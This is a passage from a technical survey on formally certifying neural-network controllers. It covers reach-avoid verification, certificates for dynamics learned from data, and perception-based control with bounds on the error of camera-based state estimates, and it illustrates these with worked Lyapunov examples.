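Proving that a controller behaves well for a limited time is less demanding. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program for "reach-avoid" problems. For a given set of starting states, it tries to prove that every trajectory reaches a goal within T steps and avoids all forbidden states on the way. It represents all T steps of the dynamics and policy as one graph and bounds them with linear functions. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either the range of a state variable at some time step or the input range of a single neuron.

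Errors build up if the steps are not kept in one graph. If a system turns a square of states by 45° in each step and the program encloses the result in an upright box, the box grows by a factor of √2 every time. After ten steps it is 32 times too wide. CLIPPER uses such boxes by default and switches to linear functions of the starting state when the boxes are too coarse.

CLIPPER's test set was a competition suite of 12 problems with given controllers. The required property holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it for six. It failed on the other two, a drone with twelve state variables and a spacecraft with four, as did every other tool in the comparison. Akinwande and colleagues count ten problems as solved, but in four of those the property is false and CLIPPER only computed the set of reachable states. One of the four is an aeroplane with twelve variables, so its controller was not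 certified. CLIPPER took half a second on a cruise-control problem where the next fastest tool took ten seconds. On a unicycle problem, another tool, CORA, was six times faster than CLIPPER.

If the goal is a certified Lyapunov level set, such a finite proof adds the starting states to the safe set.

The table lists proofs for individual systems. "Joint" means training could change the policy. For the robot arm and the second drone, the size of the set is not given as a share of the box.

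| Study | System | State variables | Policy | What the proof shows | Certified set or baseline | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Path tracking | 2 | Joint | Reaches a small core | 5 times the best earlier area | 4 s |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Joint | Reaches a small core | 330 times the best earlier volume | 21 h |
| Li and colleagues | Planar drone | 6 | Joint | Stays in one level set | dReal not reported | 58 h |
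| Wei and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Joint | Ends near the origin | 72% of box (baseline 29%) | 0.7 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Joint | Ends near the origin | 5.4% of box (baseline 0.19%) | 13 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Planar drone | 6 | Joint | Ends near the origin | dReal: no answer in 6 h | 8 min |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | Joint | Ends near the origin | dReal: no answer in 12 h | 9.5 h |
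| Akinwande and colleagues | Cruise control | 6 | Fixed | Reach-avoid, 50 steps | Fastest other tool: 10 s | 0.5 s |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Attitude control | 6 | Fixed | Reach-avoid, 30 steps | Fastest other tool: 2.4 s | 3.5 s |

### Why more variables cost so much

Even branch-and-bound needs small boxes wherever the margin is thin. Halving a box along each of n state variables produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, which is 4 for two variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve.

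Functions trained on Zubov's equation have a thin margin at the edge of the region as well as at the origin. In Li and colleagues' version, W changes at the rate −a(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖ᵖ, which approaches zero as W approaches 1. In high dimensions, most of the volume lies near the edge. Shrinking a set by 10% towards its centre removes 19% of its volume with two variables, 47% with six and 72% with twelve.

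Wei and colleagues calculate how many boxes their algorithm needs in the worst case. Take a function on a cube with sides of length 1, with slope and curvature of at most 1, and a tolerance of 0.001. Up to a constant factor, bounds that use only the Lipschitz constant need at most 2 million boxes for two variables and 2 × 10²⁰ for six. Bounds that also use the slope at the centre of each box need at most 2,000 for two variables and 2 × 10¹¹ for six. They need fewer boxes because the error of a linear approximation shrinks with the square of the box's width. This halves the exponent, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

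These figures are upper limits for one algorithm, so they do not rule out a better one that avoids the growth. The co-NP-completeness result of Yarbrough and colleagues addresses that question more directly. It applies to checking whether a ReLU network is positive, even without dynamics, so simple dynamics do not remove the difficulty.

Part of the reason is geometric. In a layer of 24 ReLU units, each unit switches on or off across a flat boundary. These 24 boundaries can divide a plane into at most 301 regions, but a ten-dimensional space into 4.5 million.

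Hardness results describe worst-case networks, which training can avoid. The main advantage of joint training is that it can do this for both the policy and v. With a fixed policy, the designer can still choose a network for v that is easy to verify, but f_π includes the policy even if that makes verification hard.

### Splitting a system into parts

The exponent falls if a large system consists of small parts that influence each other only weakly. Each part then gets its own Lyapunov function, and a short argument combines them.

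Suppose ten copies of the worked example stand in a row, and each one feels its neighbours slightly:

xᵢ′ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.5xᵢ³ + 0.1(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁).

The copies at the two ends have only one neighbour. Use |xᵢ| as the function for copy i, and let V be the largest of the ten values. After one step, no |xᵢ′| can exceed

0.5V + 0.5V³ + 0.2V = V(0.7 + 0.5V²).

This is less than V whenever 0 < V < 0.775, so every cube |xᵢ| ≤ r with r < 0.775 is a safe set for the whole row. Each inequality would involve only three variables even with a thousand copies.

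In return, the combined proof leaves out some states that converge. For example, if one copy starts at 0.9 and the others at zero, the state is outside all of these cubes but enters one within two steps and converges. The loss grows with the number of parts. With ten copies, the certified cube is 77.5% as wide as it would be if the copies were independent, so it has only 8% of the volume.

The argument also fails when the coupling is strong. If the factor 0.1 rises to 0.3, the bound becomes V(1.1 + 0.5V²), which is always above V. The row itself is then unstable, since a small push in the same direction on all ten copies grows. In other systems the combined bound can fail even though the whole system is stable, because it assumes that all neighbours push in the worst direction at once.

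Wei and colleagues name decentralised structure as a direction for future work and regard large networked systems as out of reach for now. Their drone would be hard to divide into weakly coupled parts, because its policy tilts the body to correct the horizontal position, and the tilt determines the horizontal acceleration.

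## What happens when the dynamics are learned from data?

Every proof so far started from equations for the plant, but many machines have no accurate equations because effects such as friction and wear are hard to put into a formula. An engineer can instead record the machine at work and fit a model f̂, often a neural network, that predicts the next state. A verifier can prove the decrease condition for f̂ by any of the methods above, but the machine follows f_π. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) states that its guarantees concern the state space of the learned model and become robust certificates only when someone has characterised the mismatch between the model and the machine.

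### From the model to the machine

Suppose that at every state in the checked region the model's prediction is off by at most ε:

‖f_π(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Let L_v be a Lipschitz constant of v on a region that contains both the predicted and the true next states. The error can then raise v by at most L_v·ε, so

v(f_π(x)) ≤ v(f̂(x)) + L_v·ε.

If v decreases by more than L_v·ε under the model, it therefore also decreases on the real machine. The grid check used the same argument for the distance to the nearest grid point, and an engineer who checks a learned model on a grid has to add the two margins. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) also transfers a decrease condition from an approximate model to the true dynamics. Its certificates hold for a fixed learned policy, and it leaves stability during policy updates and exploration to further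 analysis.

An example is the model f̂(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ with v(x) = x² on |x| ≤ 0.9 and a model error of at most ε = 0.02. The slope of x² is at most 1.8 in this range, so the decrease on the model must exceed 1.8 · 0.02 = 0.036. The decrease is 0.147 at x = 0.9 and 0.152 at x = 0.5, but only 0.029 at x = 0.2, and the condition holds for |x| above about 0.22. Every trajectory of the machine that starts within 0.9 of the origin therefore comes within about 0.22 of it and stays within that distance, because any state within 0.22 is followed by one within 0.14.

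With a model error, as with the disturbance w earlier, the guarantee is only that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the origin. No proof could avoid this, because a machine that follows x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + 0.02 agrees with the model to within ε everywhere but settles at about 0.04 rather than 0.

The neighbourhood can be much smaller than 0.22, though. The constant 1.8 is the slope of v at the edge of the region, and v is much flatter near the origin. If the verifier instead takes the highest value of v over all next states within ε of the prediction, the condition becomes (|f̂(x)| + 0.02)² < x², which holds down to |x| of about 0.04. Extending the guarantee all the way to the origin requires the error to vanish there. If the error is at most 0.05|x|, then |x′| ≤ 0.55|x| + 0.5|x|³, which is below |x| throughout the region. But such a bound requires the engineer to know exactly where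 the machine's equilibrium is.

Lyapunov's method suits learned models because it needs only one-step predictions, while errors can build up over many steps. The slope of f̂ reaches 1.715 at x = 0.9. If every step could magnify earlier errors by that factor, an error of 0.02 added at each step could grow to a total of about 6 after ten steps.

### Why a low average error is not enough

The argument requires an error bound ε that holds at every state. Machine-learning papers usually report an average error on test data, which can be low even when the error is large on a small set of states.

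Suppose the model above is exact except for a fault near x = 0.7. At 0.7 the true next state is 1.5, while the model predicts 0.52, and the error shrinks linearly to zero at 0.695 and 0.705. The average error over the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 is 0.0027, about a seventh of the 0.02 that the proof allows. Yet every trajectory that starts between 0.6975 and 0.7025 jumps past 1 and diverges. A test set of 200 random states has roughly a one-in-three chance of missing the fault, in which case every test error is zero.

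Because the mean error is 0.0027, the error can exceed 0.02 on at most 14% of the interval. But the mean doesn't determine where the states with large errors are, and a trajectory may pass through them.

The appendix to *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not appear to account for this difference. It defines the relative model error as an expected value, but a later inequality in the same proof uses that value to bound the error at a given state.

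Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, bounds the model's error with a stated probability instead of only averaging it. For example, the bound can be the 95th smallest of the model's errors at 99 held-out states. If a new state comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is within this bound with probability at least 95%. In the example with the fault, the bound would almost certainly be zero. The error is zero for 99.4% of random states, so the guarantee holds, but the controller still fails near 0.7.

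*Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a bound of this type for a learned disturbance term. It bounds the error of two successive state predictions by a number q, with probability at least 1 − α, then uses Lipschitz constants to convert q into a bound on the error in the disturbance. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) learns a robot's motion from expert demonstrations and applies conformal prediction to the Lyapunov and barrier conditions themselves. Such guarantees are useful where an occasional failure is acceptable, but a safe set as defined here must contain no bad states.

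### Worst-case bounds from Lipschitz constants

An engineer can rule out a hidden fault only by assuming a limit on how fast the true dynamics can change between measurements. The fault above has a slope of almost 200, so it cannot exist if the engineer knows that the slope never exceeds 2.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, turn this into a bound for a neural model. Let every point of the region lie within a distance δ of some sample, and let α be the largest error of the model at the samples. Between a sample and its surroundings, the true dynamics change by at most K_f·δ and the model by at most K_φ·δ, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. The error is therefore nowhere larger than

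K_f·δ + α + K_φ·δ.

For the model 0.5x + 0.5x³, suppose the true slope is at most 2 and the largest error at the samples, α, is 0.005. With δ = 0.004, the bound is 3.715 · 0.004 + 0.005, or just under 0.02. This δ requires 225 evenly spaced measurements on the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. Noisy measurements would add to α.

Zhou and colleagues work in continuous time, so their model predicts the rate of change of the state, and they use a bound M on the gradient of v instead of L_v. They require v to decrease under the model at a rate faster than β, where β is larger than M times the error bound. For a unicycle following a path, they give K_f below 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001, α = 0.007 and M = 4.43. The error bound is then 0.0223, and multiplying it by M gives 0.099, just below their β of 0.1. They checked the decrease condition with the solver dReal. More than two thirds of the error bound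 comes from the Lipschitz terms, even though the samples are only a ten-thousandth apart.

The method needs a lot of data. For the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables and no input, Zhou and colleagues sampled 9 million points from a 3 × 3 square. Even if those points formed a perfect grid, some states would be 0.0007 from the nearest sample, and random sampling leaves larger gaps. With six state variables, the same grid spacing would require about 7 × 10²⁰ points. A fixed policy reduces the number of samples needed, because they only have to cover the states, each paired with the action the policy picks there. Zhou and colleagues also train the policy, so their samples for the unicycle have to cover the inputs too.

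The weak point is K_f, because measured slopes give only a lower bound on this constant. If the samples miss the fault at 0.7, the steepest slope they show is about 1.7. Zhou and colleagues assume that K_f is known, and in the unicycle experiment they calculated it from the derivatives of the true dynamics, which a user with an unknown machine does not have. They also assume that the linear approximation at the origin is known, so that a quadratic function can cover the small ball that dReal leaves out. *SAD-Flower* (2025), a planning method, also relies on a pointwise error bound, and the paper states that nobody can formally guarantee that its plans obey the true dynamics without access to the true system.

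In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024) take a finite set of measurements and a Lipschitz constant and, without fitting a model, look for a function v that decreases under every system consistent with both.

Suppose x changes at an unknown rate whose slope is at most 2 in magnitude. The measured rate is −0.375 at x = 0.5 and −0.357 at x = 0.7. The point x = 0.6 is 0.1 away from each measurement, so the rate there can differ from each measured value by at most 0.2. The first measurement therefore puts the rate between −0.575 and −0.175, and the second puts it between −0.557 and −0.157. Both ranges must hold, so the rate lies between −0.557 and −0.175, which means it is certainly negative and |x| falls there. If the second measurement had instead been −0.171 at x = 0.9, the same reasoning at x = 0.7 would give a range from −0.571 to 0.025.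 The true rate at 0.7 is −0.357, but the data would no longer be enough to prove that it is negative.

With several state variables, the intervals become balls, and Tacchi and colleagues search for a piecewise-linear v that decreases for every rate in the intersection of the balls. The search is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well, however nonlinear the unknown system is. The user must supply a small set around the origin already known to lie in the region of attraction. Tacchi and colleagues chose a worst-case guarantee over a probabilistic one to avoid false positives. If the Lipschitz constant is right, sparse data can only make the proved set smaller.

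### Gaussian-process confidence bounds

A Lipschitz bound allows for the dynamics changing at the maximum rate everywhere between samples. A Gaussian process, a statistical model for an unknown function, makes a stronger assumption about smoothness and can need far fewer measurements. It treats the function's values at different states as correlated random variables. The user chooses a kernel to set these correlations, which are usually high for neighbouring states and low for distant ones. The model then uses the measurements to compute an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state x.

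Let g(x) be the gap between the true next state and an engineer's rough model. Before any measurement, suppose the estimate of g is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.05 everywhere, with a correlation of e^(−2d²) between states a distance d apart. One exact measurement then gives g = 0.04 at x = 0.3. At x = 0.55, the estimate rises to 0.035 and the standard deviation drops to 0.024. At x = −0.7, one unit from the measurement, the estimate is only 0.005 and the standard deviation is almost unchanged. So each state gets its own error bound, which is tight near the data and wide far from it.

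Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, used such bounds to certify a fixed policy in continuous time. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, did the same in discrete time and let the policy change between proofs. Their test at each grid point is

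v(μ(x)) + L_v·β·σ(x) < v(x) − L·τ,

where μ(x) now stands for the predicted next state. This is the condition derived above with ε = β·σ(x), plus the margin L·τ from the grid check.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the multiplier β. Both papers prove that, for a suitable β, the bound holds at all states and after every measurement with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a probability, such as 5%). This guarantee is much stronger than the conformal one because it covers the worst state as well as a typical one. The proof assumes a limit on the norm of g with respect to the chosen kernel, and the user must know this limit in advance. The assumption roughly means that g is no rougher than the choice of kernel implies. A narrow fault like the one at 0.7 would have a very large norm, so the assumption rules it out, just as a Lipschitz constant does.

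The experiments use a smaller multiplier than the theory requires. For 100 measurements and δ = 5%, the 2016 formula gives a multiplier of at least 363·√γ, where γ measures how much the data can reveal about g. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the multiplier to 2 and treated g as a random draw from the Gaussian process. They also used 2 in the 2017 experiment because the theoretical intervals are conservative, and they point out that the confidence then holds for each state separately, not for all states together. If 20 states had independent errors and 95% confidence each, all 20 bounds would be right only 36% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the actual loss of confidence is smaller, but the theorem's probability does not apply to the experimental sets.

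### Exploring without leaving the safe set

Measurements have to come from somewhere, and on a real machine a measurement at an unsafe state may be the last. The 2016 paper therefore collects data only where it has already established safety. It starts from a Lyapunov function and a small initial safe set, both given, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the largest level c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the test.
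2. Within the safe set, pick the state where σ is highest.
3. Drive the machine there and measure how the state changes.
4. Update the Gaussian process and return to step 1.

Each measurement lowers σ around it, so more grid points pass and the set can grow. For a variant of this loop, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with high probability it finds the largest provable level set, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements. They assume that the machine can reach any chosen state without leaving the region of attraction. In practice some states may be unreachable, which limits the loop to measuring at the others.

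The test used a simulated pendulum that could not recover from angles beyond 30°. The rough model was linear, ignored friction and had a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. A region of attraction computed from this model alone included unsafe states. Learning started from a set that extended 5° to either side, and the learned set was conservative after 100 measurements. The paper attributes this to the margin L·τ and expects a finer grid to enlarge the set.

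The method in the 2017 paper also tries actions that the policy would not choose. It allows an action if the upper bound on v at the next state is at most c. In the worked example with c = 0.81, suppose an action at x = 0.5 is predicted to take the state to 0.7, with an error of at most 0.1. Then v at the next state is at most 0.49 + 1.8 · 0.1 = 0.67, which is below 0.81, so the action is safe to try. It raises v from 0.25, but the policy can bring the state back afterwards.

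Between measurements, the algorithm improves the policy by gradient descent and computes a new level set for it. If the new set is smaller, the engineer can return to the previous policy, whose certificate still holds. Berkenkamp and colleagues again tested the method on a simulated pendulum, with a policy network of two layers of 32 ReLU units. After 50 measurements, the certified set had grown and lay inside the true one, the controller performed much better than at the start, and the pendulum had never fallen. The pendulum in both studies has only two state variables, and they acknowledge that the grid prevents the method from scaling to many more.

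In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) replace the fixed policy with model predictive control, which uses a model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Their method computes confidence intervals around the whole predicted trajectory and requires every plan to end in a known safe set, so that, with high probability, there is always a safe way to continue. They tested it on a pendulum and a cart-pole.

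### Neural models with estimated errors

Neural networks can learn from far more data than a standard Gaussian process can, but they have no comparable theorem about their errors. In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network that outputs both a prediction and a standard deviation. An extra term in the loss pushes the standard deviation up for states and actions unlike those in the training data. The method assumes that the true next state lies within the predicted range with high probability, but Gallieri and colleagues admit that most neural models have difficulty satisfying this.

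They train v and the policy with a loss modelled on the classifier of Richards and colleagues. For each state, the loss takes the highest value of v over several possible next states, which are the corners of a diamond around the prediction. The diamond has four corners when there are two state variables, and the standard deviations set its size. If v were convex, its maximum over the diamond would always be at a corner, but a neural v can be higher elsewhere in the diamond. The standard deviation the network can output is also capped, at 0.01 in the pendulum experiment, however far a state is from the data.

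After training, a sampling test draws random states between a low and a high level of v and checks that v doesn't rise, then draws states inside the low level and checks that none jumps past the high one. Gallieri and colleagues ran this test on the simulated pendulum with 5,000 samples, and the learned sets passed at the first attempt. Passing at 5,000 independent states gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.06% of the states are violations. But the test used the simulator itself in place of the learned model, so it didn't check whether the standard deviations cover the model's errors. Without a simulator, the test would have to rely on those standard deviations.

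The safe set grew with more data, up to about 90,000 points. Gallieri and colleagues also tested an exploration controller. In a single run of 50,000 steps, it covered 67% of the area that a half-random strategy covered in 50 shorter runs. They left it to future work to combine the model, the safe set and exploration in one continuous loop.

Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, use a learned v to score the last state of each plan. Their theorem assumes that the one-step model error never exceeds some μ, and it gives a limit on μ below which the controller still brings the system into a neighbourhood of the target:

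μ² < (1 − λ)·ℓ / (L_V·L^(2N)).

Here ℓ is the level of the safe set, λ < 1 is the factor by which v shrinks at each step, N is the number of planned steps, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and the constant L_V limits how fast v grows. Each extra planned step divides the tolerable error by L. With L = 1.5, a five-step plan tolerates only a fifth of the error that a one-step plan does. Partly for this reason, Mittal and colleagues plan just one step ahead and use v to account for the rest.

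They suggest deriving μ from Lipschitz constants or estimating it from a test set. Lipschitz constants give a worst-case bound like that of Zhou and colleagues, while a test-set estimate can miss the worst state.

The theorem also requires a formally verified v, but the experiments check v on validation data instead. For a simulated car with a learned model, 7.7% of the validation points failed the decrease test in the best round. The controller still brought the car close to its target in 86% of test runs, compared with 81% for the controller that had supplied the training examples. The two controllers reached the target without breaking a limit in 72.7% and 73.3% of runs, respectively. Standard reinforcement-learning methods reached the target in at most 15% of runs. Mittal and colleagues recommend formal verification before any real-world use, and the failures on the validation set suggest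 that this v would not have passed.

### Certificates fitted to trajectories

In *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, Shen (2025) trains a network on recordings of a robot following a reference path, without using a model or an error bound. The network produces a function v of the tracking error and its rate of change. The method needs no access to the controller's code, which is useful if the controller is proprietary. The function is positive by construction, and the loss penalises recorded moments at which v fails to fall. Because real recordings are noisy, Shen tolerates some violations and requires only that v rise no faster than a positive constant ε.

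That condition does not force v to fall. Let v = e², where e is the tracking error, and let ε = 0.01 per second. An error that grows as 0.1·√t satisfies the condition at every moment, yet it reaches 1 after 100 seconds and 6 after an hour, and it never stops growing. Shen refers to input-to-state stability, a standard notion for systems under disturbance, but the usual Lyapunov condition for it includes a negative term, missing here, that makes v fall whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance.

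Even a strict decrease along the recordings would prove little about other states. For any finite set of recordings that end at the target, one could define v as the time left until arrival. This v decreases along every recording, regardless of what the robot does from untried starting states. Shen's paper describes the network and its loss but reports no experiments and gives no argument that the fit extends to unrecorded states. A fitted v could still help an engineer notice when a robot starts to behave differently than it did in the recordings.

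## Can a bound on perception error carry a certificate over to camera images?

The Lyapunov conditions compare the values of v at the current state and the next, so a controller with a certificate normally needs the state as input. A camera-based controller receives only an image, a long list of brightness values.

### What an image leaves out

One image can match several states. A photograph of a pendulum shows the angle but not the angular velocity, so a pendulum at rest at 10° looks the same as one swinging through 10°. The two need different torques, but a policy that uses only the latest image has to apply the same torque to both.

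Two successive images do reveal the velocity, though less accurately than the angle. If the images are 0.2 seconds apart and each angle is off by up to 0.01 radians, the errors can put the velocity estimate off by up to 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 radians per second.

There is also no exact formula for the image in a real scene, and a verifier needs an expression for each step of the computation. The closed loop is now x′ = f(x, π(q(x))), where q turns the state into an image. q depends on the lens, the light, the background and every surface in view.

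Treating the pixels as the state doesn't work. A 64×64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, so a grid with 90 values per pixel has 90⁴⁰⁹⁶ points, or about 10⁸⁰⁰⁴, and nearly all of them are noise that no camera would produce. Branch-and-bound doesn't need a uniform grid, but halving the range of every pixel once produces about 10¹²³³ boxes. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either, because the present image does not determine the next one. A pendulum at rest and one swinging through the same position give the same image now but different images a moment later, so there is no image-to-image map to which the Lyapunov conditions could apply.

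Far fewer images can occur in practice. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) used 64×64 images of a blurry white circle on a black background. The circle's horizontal and vertical position determine the whole image, so a grid with 90 values for each coordinate has only 8,100 images. The first remedy therefore keeps the certificate in the state space. A perception network estimates the state from the image, and the proof allows for the network's largest possible error.

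### How much error a certificate can absorb

Let the estimate be x + e, where the perception error e is never larger than ε. The policy then applies π(x + e) instead of π(x). If L_π is a Lipschitz constant of the policy and L_u limits how strongly the action moves the next state, then

v(f(x, π(x + e))) ≤ v(f_π(x)) + L_v·L_u·L_π·ε.

This bound has the same form as the one for a learned model, with L_u·L_π·ε in place of the model error. A policy that reacts less sharply to its input can therefore tolerate a larger perception error, provided v still falls fast enough under that policy.

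In the worked example, the error has the same effect as the earlier disturbance w:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ − e.

The interval |x| ≤ r is invariant under every allowed sequence of errors exactly when 0.5r + 0.5r³ + ε ≤ r, which means ε ≤ (r − r³)/2. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.192 at r = 0.577.

| Largest error ε | Largest invariant interval | Where trajectories end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | \|x\| ≤ 0.94 | within about 0.10 |
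| 0.10 | \|x\| ≤ 0.87 | within about 0.21 |
| 0.15 | \|x\| ≤ 0.78 | within about 0.34 |
| 0.20 | none | no guarantee |

As the error bound ε grows, the invariant interval shrinks slowly at first and then disappears. Suppose an engineer measures errors of up to 0.1 in daylight, but they reach 0.2 at dusk. The daytime certificate covers 87% of the original region of attraction, but at dusk no interval around zero is invariant. The proof therefore depends on ε bounding the error for every image the camera will take.

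### Certificates over the state and the estimation error

The table assumes that the error can take any value up to ε at every step. An observer, a program that estimates the state and corrects the estimate with each new measurement, can shrink the error. It can also recover a velocity that no single measurement shows.

Suppose an observer halves the error at each step, so that e′ = 0.5e. Take V = |x| + 3|e| as a joint Lyapunov candidate for the state and the error. One step later,

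V′ ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5|x|³ + 2.5|e|,

which is below V whenever |x| < 1 and x and e are not both zero. Every level set with V ≤ c and c < 1 is therefore safe. Even an initial error of 0.2 is acceptable if |x| starts below 0.4, and the state then converges to the origin itself. A permanent error of the same size left no invariant interval at all.

Yang, Dai and colleagues certified neural networks this way in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. Their observer updates its estimate x̂ by the rule

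x̂′ = f(x̂, u) + N(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − N(x̂, 0),

where N is a neural network, y is the actual measurement and h(x̂) is the measurement that the estimate implies. If the estimate is exactly right, the two N terms cancel and the next estimate is right too. The policy receives both x̂ and y, which lets it react differently to two states that happen to have the same estimate. Training adjusts the policy, the observer and the Lyapunov function together. It includes a separate penalty on the observer's prediction error, because without it the observer can become unstable.

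The certificate has twice as many variables as the plant. For a pendulum, verification with α,β-CROWN took 94 seconds when the controller received only the angle, compared with 33 seconds when it received the full state. The other test, a drone that keeps a constant height using six laser distance readings, had eight variables and took 8.9 hours to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the same joint formulation, so it also needs the extra variables and an additional network.

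The laser readings are much easier to handle than camera images because geometry gives h exactly. A ray at angle φ from a drone at height y and tilt θ has length y/cos(θ − φ), cut off at 5 metres. Both the observer and the proof contain this formula. Yang and colleagues also assume that only the initial conditions are uncertain, so the measurements have no noise. They leave images to future work.

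Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, also allow for unknown forces. Their observer estimates the state and the combined effect of everything missing from a linear model, such as the air cushion under a drone near the ground. The certificate is a quadratic function of the two estimation errors. To prove it valid, they build one large matrix from the network's weights and require all its eigenvalues to be negative, a condition called a linear matrix inequality. The proof covers all estimation errors at once, without a grid.

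Enforcing the matrix condition throughout training is slow for large networks, so Wang and colleagues first penalise violations of the decrease condition at sampled errors, then fine-tune the network until the matrix condition holds. They tested the observers on a simulated drone and a simulated underwater vehicle, and compared training strategies on a model of the X-29 aircraft.

The proof assumes a limit on how fast the unknown force can change. While the force keeps changing, the estimate lags behind it, so the error becomes small but may not reach zero. The proof also requires the measurement to be a fixed linear function of the state, such as the position. A camera could supply this measurement only through a perception network, and the proof would then have to account for the network's error.

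### Error bounds near the training images

A perception network tends to be accurate close to its training data and unreliable elsewhere. This makes the argument circular, since the perception error stays small only if the machine stays near states in the training data, which it does only if the error is small. Dean, Matni and colleagues found a condition under which both hold.

They assume linear dynamics with known coefficients and an unknown map from state to image. Let S limit how fast the perception error can grow with the distance from a training state, and let R₀ be the largest error at the training images themselves. Let d be the distance that the machine would keep from the training states with perfect perception, and let Φ be the factor by which the controller can turn perception errors into extra distance. Then

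distance ≤ d + Φ·error, and error ≤ R₀ + S·distance.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

error ≤ (R₀ + S·d)/(1 − S·Φ),

provided that S·Φ is below 1 and the distance stays within the radius where S is valid. With R₀ = 0.02, S = 0.2, d = 0.1 and Φ = 2, the error is at most 0.067 and the distance at most 0.233. With S = 0.5 the product S·Φ is 1, and no bound follows. (The theorem in the paper has d where this derivation gives S·d, so its bound can be too low when S is above 1.)

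An engineer can meet the condition with a better network, which lowers S, or with a less sensitive controller, which lowers Φ. Dean, Matni and colleagues show that the condition is no stricter than necessary for one class of systems, by constructing a perception error with slope S that destabilises the machine as soon as Φ reaches 1/S.

To estimate S, they sample densely around each training state and take the steepest slope, plus a margin. The number of samples depends on the number of state variables, not pixels, so they don't need the 10⁸⁰⁰⁴ points. But the margin requires a Lipschitz constant for the perception error and an assumption about where the steepest slope occurs. Neither can come from measurements alone, as with the constant K_f for learned dynamics.

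The experiments used the circle images and 800×600 dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. In both, the controller had to move a point mass along a repeating path, so the experiments did not include a car's real dynamics. For the dashboard views, perception used either a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images or a method that matched each image against roughly 200 stored images with known positions. Over 200 runs per setting, controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data. Standard controllers that treated perception error as ordinary noise drifted away from that data until perception failed.

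These bounds extend to new states only within the chosen radius of a training state. They do not cover new lighting, because the theory assumes the image is a fixed function of the state, and changing the light changes that function. Dean, Matni and colleagues remark that many of the results extend to image noise if its effect on the perception output is bounded, but someone still has to establish that bound.

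One could also sample lighting. Adding two lighting variables, such as brightness and the angle of the sun, would raise the circle example from 8,100 images to about 66 million. Backgrounds are harder to sample, since no short list of numbers describes every possible one.

### Barrier functions with a margin for perception error

An engineer can also use a barrier function to correct a policy while the machine runs. At each moment, a filter replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin for perception error to that condition.

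Suppose x changes at the rate u and must stay below 1. Let h(x) = 1 − x, which is positive on the safe side. The usual condition requires h to fall at a rate no greater than its current value, which means u ≤ 1 − x. If the camera estimate x̂ is 0.7, the filter allows speeds up to 0.3. But if the estimate can be off by 0.2, the true state may be 0.9, where the condition allows speeds only up to 0.1. The robust condition, u ≤ 1 − x̂ − 0.2, limits the speed to 0.1.

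In general the margin is ε(a + b‖u‖), where a and b come from Lipschitz constants of the terms in the barrier condition. The margin grows with the size of the action because the effect of an action on h can vary with the state, and the filter has only an estimate of the state.

The same inequality gives the error that the method can tolerate at each state. Let F(x) be the rate at which h changes with no action, let G(x) be the sensitivity of that rate to the action, and let the usual condition allow h to fall at a rate of up to α(h). A safe action exists if

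ε(x) < max{ ‖G(x)‖/(2b), (F(x) + α(h(x)))/(2a) }.

So larger camera errors are acceptable where the action strongly affects h, or where the machine would stay safe without any action. Dean, Taylor and colleagues use this to decide where to collect training images. In their simplified error model, the error at a state is at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training states within a distance γ. With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.3, nine nearby training states give a bound of 0.15, and 36 give 0.10. As with learned dynamics, a low average error would not be enough.

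The test used a simulated Segway, 800 labelled images from a fixed virtual camera, and an assumed ε of 0.2. The Segway stayed in its safe set with the robust filter but left it with the ordinary one. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

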